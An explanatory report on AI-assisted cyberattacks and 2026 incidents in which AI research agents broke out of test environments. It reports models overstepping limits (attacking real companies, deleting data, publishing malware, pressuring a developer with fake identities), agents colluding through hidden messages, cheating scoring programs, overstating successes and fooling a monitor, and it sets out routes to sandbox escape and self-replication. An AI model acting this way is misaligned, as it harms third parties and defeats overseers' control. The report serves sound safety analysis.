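Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five of them. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse.

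| Attackers | Targets | What they reached | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | Made each targeting decision |
| GTG-50014, suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion network | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another | Set general goals and demanded payment |
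| GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student records, a retailer's live systems and citizens' addresses | Built the system and joined in some intrusions |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Booking and finance companies, then about 30 AI companies in four days | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI company's access keys | Set the scope for each target |
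| GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media organisations and others | Internal access to at least 14 | Ran the whole operation alone |

The activist's case is probably the clearest example of how much one person can now do. The activist combined stolen data with earlier leaks, then published a service that let anyone look up supporters of a political movement by name. For a month, the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The legitimate customers paid for the attacks, which appeared to come from their accounts.

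GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic found no attacks that used Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

More autonomy did not always mean more harm. According to Anthropic, people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. Autonomy mainly made each attack take less effort, so organisations that would previously have been too much trouble to attack became worthwhile targets.

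### A free attack framework

In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a free program that coordinates several AI agents to test a network's security. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and other attackers had been using it since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

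ARTEX doesn't include a model, so its user has to connect one. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because they were cheap and appeared to lack safeguards against this use. The developer removed the original program in October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies and a commercial version are still available.

Early reports disagree about the damage. Infosecurity Magazine reported that one attack, which went through customers of the cloud backup company ConnectWise, gave access to more than 2,250 further organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains that the attackers tried to sign in to that many organisations. The security company Huntress found that they had compromised at least 162, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks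 Worldwide*. That is about 7% of the organisations they tried.

The reports on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ even more. Citing the security company CrowdStrike, iAfrica reports that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike but reports about 140 breaches in 11 days. One of the two may have confused attempted breaches with successful ones.

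If the lower figure is right, more than nine in ten attempts failed, as most of GTG-1002's did. But an attacker who tries 200 networks and gets into one in twenty will still get into about ten.

In South Korea, an attacker stole personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Police there also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang used ARTEX in most of the attacks and stole about 8.2 million records.

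Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking decoy computers it had set up. In the largest campaign, the agents looked for keys to commercial AI models, and the attackers used the stolen keys to pay for further searches. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other computers. Such claims need checking because Claude had overstated its successes to GTG-1002.

### The Last Ones: a simulated attack in 32 steps

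Records of real attacks rarely show how much a skilled operator contributed or how often the agent failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests more directly what a model can do without human help by telling it to attack a simulated network, known as a cyber range. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The model has to complete 32 steps, from examining the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

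AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

By May, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

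Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and the difference between three and six successes could easily be due to chance. But there is other evidence that the newer version was better. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a second range, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

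AISI's cyber range took five months to design and build. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against it lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the same model, which may refer to a single run.

### What a simulated network lacks

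The Last Ones had no security staff or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

Zero Energy removed some of these limits because its computers had automatic protection. But nobody was watching the alarms, and AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and, unlike most companies' networks, had no cloud services. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

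A security team could make a large difference. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, which may trigger alerts, although its speed leaves little time to respond. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September, found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%), even though it was much better at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened".

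The tests may also understate what an attacker could do. AISI limited how much text the models could process on The Last Ones, and the models were still improving when they reached the limit. Better software or a skilled person steering the agent could improve their results. AISI described its Zero Energy findings as a lower bound.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards off, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, and so can anyone who uses a capable enough open-weight model. AISI found that the gap between open-weight and leading models on cyber tasks had narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months. It cautioned that open-weight models might take longer to match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

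Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An attacker who can try many organisations could succeed by breaking into the less secure ones.

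### What an attacker would lose without network tools

Suppose an attack on one network takes 2,000 commands, and a person needs 30 seconds to paste each into a terminal and copy back the result. That comes to almost 17 hours of copying for one network and 500 hours for thirty. A state could pay people to do this, but a lone activist probably couldn't keep it up. The attacker would also lose the agent's ability to work overnight and to respond within seconds when something changes.

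Other parts of an attack would lose much less without a connected agent. An attacker may need to copy a piece of malicious software or a convincing email from a chatbot only once. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A chatbot could also help sort stolen files if someone pasted in the text.

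Attackers can also look for unknown flaws without connecting to a victim's network. GTG-10007's agents found several by examining copies of security products in the group's own laboratory. The agents needed tools for this work, but the group would have needed a connection to the victim only to exploit the flaws.

Still, coordination matters a great deal to the most dangerous attackers. When Anthropic compared the banned accounts, it found that the high-risk ones now differed from the rest in how they organised the AI's work, and no longer in their technical skill. This coordination would suffer most if people had to relay every command by hand.

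In practice, an AI company can't take these tools away, because the attackers run them in their own software. The company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. If the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the model's developer can't do any of these things.

### How defenders use the same access

A company can give its own agent access to things an outside attacker doesn't start with, including source code, administrator accounts and security records. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. The models found several real problems, which AISI fixed, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

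Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with the AI model Mythos, according to Rescorla. Mozilla had early access to the model, and he doesn't think most software makers can count on that advantage. Attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws and use them before the makers have distributed fixes. Mozilla's Holley argues that the number of flaws is finite, so defenders could eventually remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen but expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term.

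Agents can also respond to attacks in progress. AISI and the NCSC suggest using AI to sort alerts, block suspicious traffic and isolate suspicious programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. An intrusion that takes less than three hours may be over before anyone arrives at work to stop it. But an agent that can block traffic can also block real customers by mistake, so a company has to decide which actions the agent may take without approval.

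Many useful defences don't require AI. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours and to remove internet access from any system that doesn't need it. An old, unused supplier website is a good place to start, since the FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective at breaking into neglected systems like this.

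## Research systems that reached outside computers in 2026

In 2026, AI systems that companies were testing or training broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. Most were doing security exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Some had an internet connection left open by mistake, and others got through a barrier that should have kept them in. A few had web access from the start and used it in ways their task did not call for.

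| System | Access its operators intended | What it reached | Known damage | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models in security tests, from January | None | Several real companies | Stolen login details and data, deleted records | Anthropic, up to seven months later |
| OpenAI agents in security tests, July | An internal service for installing software | Hugging Face and other platforms | Stolen login details and some private data | Hugging Face within five days, OpenAI after nine |
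| OpenAI agent in training, 20 September | A filtered network | An outside chatbot | None reported | OpenAI, within days |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test, summer | The live internet, to attack a simulated network | Real software developers | Attempts to plant malicious software | The UK AI Security Institute, which reported it on 4 August |
| Claude models on ordinary websites | Live websites, with limits | A university server, real forms, paid-for data | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Anthropic, which reported it on 9 October |
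| OpenAI agent, June | Probably the live web | An Australian government statistics portal | Unauthorised access | Public in late September |
| Agents in a Trajectory Labs test, October | The live web | Epoch AI's website | No private data accessed | Epoch AI published a report |

### Tests that somebody left connected

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents, and by the next day it had found three, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions in each test told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. But the test machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood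 each other about the set-up.

The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions, though they still had their safety training. Anthropic says the missing safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its practice target was an invented company whose name matched the web address of a real one. In four runs the model had trouble reaching the practice target and attacked the real company instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. As Anthropic reported in September, it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on.

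Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security system removed it, and 15 real computers ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them. The model used that company's leaked login details to get into its database, although the company had no part in the test.

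The last of the three was a research model that Anthropic does not plan to release. When it could not reach its practice target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had also missed a batch of test records in its search. In August, while gathering material for an independent review METR was preparing, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Irregular had built this test too, and had made the same mistake about internet access.

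Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone watching live would have had plenty of time to step in. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a model from Meta also hacked a real company during a safety test. The article argues that companies have too little control over the places where they deliberately remove a model's safeguards. The Claude cases support this, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the machines were online.

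### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had tried harder to isolate its test environment. Its agents had no internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents found flaws in this service that let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during training. A team at the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the agents' message board or how much it mattered. They had the service rebuilt, and the security tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were back online.

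Most of the agents behind the attack ran on an unreleased research model with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. Agents that were stuck on their exercises began looking for answers on other companies' platforms. On 9 July, one took control of a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. From 11 July, agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took private data and login details, including some for the company's messaging system. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

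Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The agents had meanwhile moved on to OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert that day led to an investigation, and the next day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, nine days after the main attack began and 55 days after an agent first got online.

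OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

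The agents' aim was narrow. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in his own summary of the review that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheated answers. Some had read online that the program also checked how a model had found the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

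For the independent review, three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The review therefore covers how the agents worked together during the attack, but not the warning signs of May and June or the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

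On 26 August, OpenAI promised better isolation. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent a query to a chatbot outside the company, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. The query was much less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, but it happened two months after OpenAI had learned that its barriers could fail.

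### Agents with web access that went beyond their task

AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model again had no cybersecurity safeguards. Its task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. When its first attempts failed, it turned to real people. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), it invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to accept malicious software.

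Anthropic reviewed the case and reported on 23 October that the model was "very difficult to shift" from the attack once it had begun. Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and that it was dealing with real developers was not enough to stop it.

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder, and most did not involve security exercises. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip with made-up information. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator. In another run, Haiku submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step.

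ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Claude Mythos Preview got an error while using a university's scientific analysis tool, then ran its own commands on the university's server. Other models obtained public data that websites charge for. Some of the affected sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic considers all of these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

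The invented police tip would have been harmless in a chat window, but it became a possible problem for a murder investigation because the model could submit a form, which requires no hacking.

The Australian case probably belongs with these. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal for medical statistics, according to RTVI's *Канадский госсайт пытались взломать ИИ-агенты*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public in late September, and OpenAI apologised soon after.

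Several similar events from the same weeks suggest that the agent was doing web research. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found that AI agents had made 899 requests to a search service of Canada's national archives on 28 May and 9 June, apparently to find out about divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests looked like hacking attempts, and all of them seem to have failed. On 17 June agents sent over 200,000 requests, including another failed attack, to an American government service with data about schools. They were looking for information that matched a question in a test of how well AI systems find information online.

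Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had already attributed to the company. It suspects the agents used a public web archive to get around limits set by their developer or by the websites. If OpenAI had intended to keep the agent in the Australian case off the live web, then a barrier failed in that case, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face.

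Safety testing caused the last of these incidents. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes three events in October during an outside test involving the company Trajectory Labs. The test was meant to examine a model's alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The agents looked for weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but they accessed no private data. Epoch AI has not verified which model the agents used.

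### How often did this happen?

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about 0.0043% of runs, or roughly 1 in 23,500. The same events can give very different rates depending on how they are counted.

| What is counted | Cases | Records searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a break-in, July search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
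| Separate incidents, July search | 3 | 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Runs with a break-in, September search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

In September Anthropic searched nearly all the records it could, including training runs and the logs of helper agents. An automatic filter flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. Most of the 481 million had little to do with hacking, so the much lower rate does not mean that the models were safer than the July figures suggested.

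The figure of 1 in 23,500 covers only security tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online. It leaves out the batch of records containing the January case, the AISI test, everything at other companies and all ordinary customer use. It also leaves out milder misbehaviour, such as the false police tip.

The most useful number would be the break-in rate among runs that had an open connection and a practice target the model could not reach. If there were only 1,000 such runs (a hypothetical number), six break-ins would mean a rate of about 1 in 167. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and found the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The models may behave differently in a simulation, but these results suggest the break-ins were rare mainly because few runs had these conditions.

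Companies also run a lot of tests. At 1 in 23,500, a million similar runs would lead to about 43 break-ins.

### What caused the incidents

Configuration mistakes let the Claude models in Irregular's tests get online. Anthropic believes none of these four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been isolated as planned. In July, it described the first three as closer to operational failures than model failures.

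But a configuration mistake explains only what a model could reach, not what it did with that access. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its test, and OpenAI's agents had to get through a barrier. Even with an open connection, a careful human tester would probably have hesitated before uploading malware to a public software library. Mythos 5 needed an email address to upload its malware, and it first tried to find money for a phone number so it could register the address.

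Anthropic first attributed such behaviour to a false belief that the real websites were simulated. The models had been told there was no internet, security exercises often include realistic details, and in their written reasoning the models kept describing real websites as part of a simulation. If the models had believed this, they would have had no reason to think they were harming anyone.

In September Anthropic partly withdrew that explanation. It had taken records of the incidents, changed some of the evidence and rerun the models from that point. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded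 that the task had biased the model's reading of the evidence, and that the model was also reckless.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that this was unauthorised. The research model had chosen to stop, which looked like the most encouraging result in July, but it continued the attack in most repeats from the same point.

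A false belief may therefore have contributed, but it can't explain everything. It explains the AISI case particularly poorly, because Mythos 5 was difficult to stop even after Anthropic told it that the developers were real. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why it acts. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

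Many of the incidents began when a model could not complete its task. An agent that cannot succeed legitimately or easily give up has more time to try other methods. Two of the Claude models attacked real companies after failing to reach their practice targets, and Mythos 5 turned to the GitHub developer after its first attempts had failed. In the test at OpenAI, 198 of the 898 exercises (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board.

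Training can make this worse. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completed tasks, and an agent that gets its reward by cheating is more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools during one training run that contributed to its research model. The training reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often as the run went on.

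To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

The experiment is good evidence that rewarding shortcuts can cause such attacks, but it does not prove that this happened with Mythos 5. A normal training programme contains far fewer faulty tasks than the experiment did. When Anthropic checked its own training tasks in April, it found problems in more than 10% of them. It also looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. Examples of this reasoning appeared in the training records but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward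 them.

The evidence that training was a cause is therefore stronger at OpenAI, which saw cheating increase during training. Even there, training explains only why the agents looked for a way out, which they found because of flaws in the internal service.

### Attacks on targets outside the task

Real incidents are too rare, and their conditions too varied, for a fair comparison of models. AISI therefore tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install) against simulated targets outside its task, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

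Astra's rate was more than four times as high as Sol's, but Astra wasn't necessarily four times as willing to attack. The test counted completed attacks, and a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts, so Sol may have tried about as often and failed more often. Completed attacks matter most to a company whose software is under attack, and their number went up either way.

The 29.2% figure comes from one scenario without classifiers, so it does not predict how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that such safeguards can help. When it replayed the three incidents from its July report, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them, and Claude Code's automatic checks would have blocked two.

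### Breaking into a computer and copying a model

An agent can break into a company's servers while its model keeps running elsewhere. OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's computers, but their models stayed on OpenAI's servers, and each new step had to come from there. So OpenAI could stop the agents by ending their runs. Programs they had left behind might have kept working for a while, but without a model directing them.

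To keep operating outside its developer's control, a model would have to copy its weights to another computer and run there. This is often called self-replication, and it requires three things that most of these agents did not have.

- **The weights.** An agent's sandbox normally contains only its tools and files, while the weights are on separate, better protected machines. They are also very large. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even if each weight needs only one byte, and sending that much data at one gigabit per second takes more than two hours.
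- **Hardware.** Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each.
- **Money or stolen access.** If each of those chips cost $3 an hour to rent (an assumed price), the copy would need more than $900 a day to keep running.

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI tested five models on each of these steps with 86 tasks, which covered obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, and keeping a copy running. The models could rent cloud computers and steal weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded within ten attempts at least half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication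 but were improving quickly.

Those models are now old, and some of the steps seem to have become easier. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found working login details by themselves and took control of other people's servers. Money still seems to have been an obstacle for Mythos 5, which tried several ways to pay for a phone number, but none worked.

Copying is much easier for an open-weight model that runs on its owner's computer, because the weights are already there. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, told two such models to make a running copy of themselves on the same machine. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. Neither had to steal weights or find hardware, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model could copy itself out of a company's data centre.

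None of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved self-replication. Anthropic says no model copied itself out in the three cases it reported in July. OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face attack lists stolen login details, private data and control over servers, but no copied weights. The agents probably came closest on 19 July, when they took over the cluster on OpenAI's own network and reached some of the company's cloud passwords. OpenAI has since locked away the research model's weights and is tightening access to the weights of its other models.

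## Taking research systems off the live internet

AI companies gave research systems access to the live web largely to train them to use it. A product such as ChatGPT agent has to search, compare pages, fill in forms and recover when a site fails to load. Models learn much of this through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards them for completing tasks, so they need many tasks to practise on. The Decoder describes OpenAI training agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. These are simulated computers, and one real computer can run several.

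The tasks can be ordinary. In one, according to the Israeli news site ynet, an agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a post the person had written. Most people would start with a search engine. Tests need similar tools, because a company can't find out whether its agent can book a table without giving it a booking site to try.

The live web is a convenient place for AI agents to practise because it already exists and stays up to date. But every request an agent makes there goes to someone who has not agreed to be part of an experiment. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI acknowledges that web access also gives a capable agent with the wrong aims a chance to affect systems outside the company's control. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to remove some of this access.

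### From pauses to disconnection

At first the companies stopped some of their work while they repaired the barriers around it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's first pause on 18 August. In October both companies announced that they had gone further and removed live web access from some of this work.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or cut off |
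|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet, and two weeks of RL training on its latest models meant for release |
| August | Anthropic | Outside security tests of unreleased models, its own security tests for a shorter time, and several weeks of higher-risk RL training |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models |
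| 9 October | Anthropic | Live web access in all internal evaluations |
| Announced 23 October | OpenAI | Live internet access when training frontier models, its most advanced ones |

OpenAI designed its August controls so that no single failure could let a program reach the internet. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot anyway. The company has since added two separate blocks and says either one would have prevented this.

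In its October post, OpenAI wrote that the responsible approach was "to conduct frontier model training with no internet access", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A statement OpenAI published the same day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), describes the September agent as getting outside an "offline world" that the company had built earlier. So the rule was already partly in force before the September incident. OpenAI had taken this training offline, and it spent the pause sealing the environment more tightly.

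Anthropic's October decision applies to evaluations and OpenAI's to training, though OpenAI adds that most testing doesn't need the internet either. Anthropic had separately set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which affects much more than tests. But *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had also worked around website restrictions while staff were using it inside the company, and a rule about evaluations does not cover that use.

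Customers' products can still browse the live web, so a model that has run only offline will first access it as part of a product, where the model will normally have more safeguards than it had in research.

### How an offline web works

The simplest substitute for the live web is a store of saved pages. One program copies websites in advance, and another indexes which words appear on which pages. The agent gets the usual tools for searching and reading, but they use the store instead of the live web. If the agent searches for restaurants that are open on Friday, the search tool checks the index and returns a list of saved pages. If the agent requests a page that nobody saved, it gets an error.

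A developer who wants an agent to attempt a restaurant booking offline needs a simulated website with its own database, because a saved page can't process the booking. The site accepts a name and a time and displays a confirmation, but sends nothing to a real restaurant. Afterwards the developer can check the database to see whether the agent chose the right evening, then reset the site for the next attempt.

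An agent that can run code might still try to contact a real address directly, so the network has to block outbound traffic by default and allow only connections on a short approved list. Blocking only known dangers is much easier to get wrong, because the agent can reach any address someone forgot to block.

Even a sealed test may need one approved connection, because the model often runs on a different computer from the sandbox. Anthropic asks outside testers to let a security test connect only to the model's API. It also asks them to keep the access keys outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them, and to check the configuration before every evaluation.

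### OpenAI's offline world and Google's Mirror Web

OpenAI trains agents offline on what it calls "a cached version of the web", meaning a stored copy. The agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for controlling a computer, but all of these stay in isolated spaces and can communicate only with approved agents. This setup is meant to let models learn web skills without touching anyone else's systems.

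Google's version, called Mirror Web, became public in November 2026. It consists of websites that AI agents have built, including online shops, social networks and recipe sites. According to GoogleWatchBlog, some of these agents research and program a site, while others look at the pages, click the buttons and report errors until it works. An agent under test sees a normal web address, such as YouTube's, but its browser is connected to a local server.

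Google uses these sites to test agents that act for users, for example by shopping. On a real site, each test could cost money and leave a retailer with an order to process. Mirror Web also lets Google plant hostile instructions anywhere on a page to see whether the agent obeys them, which it could not reasonably do on another company's site.

OpenAI's system protects other organisations from models in training, while Google's helps protect the people who will later use an agent on the real web. A store of real pages covers a far wider range of subjects than purpose-built sites, but purpose-built sites are better for practising placing orders and filling in forms.

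### Blocked networks and air gaps

In July, OpenAI relied on software settings to keep its test environment offline. According to Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan pointed out in a talk that this was not an air gap. An air-gapped system has no physical connection to the internet, so a mistake in its software settings can't put it online, though someone could still plug in a cable or carry data out on a drive.

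OpenAI's training cluster still isn't air-gapped. The company kept some connections for metrics (measurements of how a run is going), logs and authentication (checking who is trying to connect). Its researchers also run their experiments remotely. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

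Some of these connections make the system safer. If logs could not leave the cluster, staff elsewhere could not quickly see that an agent was misbehaving. But each connection is also a possible way out for an agent. When OpenAI told its own agents to attack the new set-up, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service with limited internet access, although the company says they found no easy route to the internet that they could hide from its monitors.

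A data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction, is a compromise between a blocked network and an air gap. American rules require either a data diode or an air gap between a nuclear plant's reactor safety systems and outside communications. A training cluster could send its logs out through a diode, and an agent that used the link would get no reply. But the researchers would need another way to send commands in.

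Vaughan proposes disconnecting the most dangerous targets and leaving nearly everything else online. His list includes power grids, water supplies, air traffic control and the command of weapons. In July, attackers hit more than 30 small water systems in Minnesota without needing AI, because the control units were online and poorly protected. Disconnecting these systems protects them from ordinary criminals as well as from AI agents, including agents running on open-weight models that no company can cut off. Disconnection would not have helped Hugging Face, whose business depends on people reaching it over the internet.

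### Is full separation worth the price?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require research teams to live inside them, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. He also doubted that the added safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

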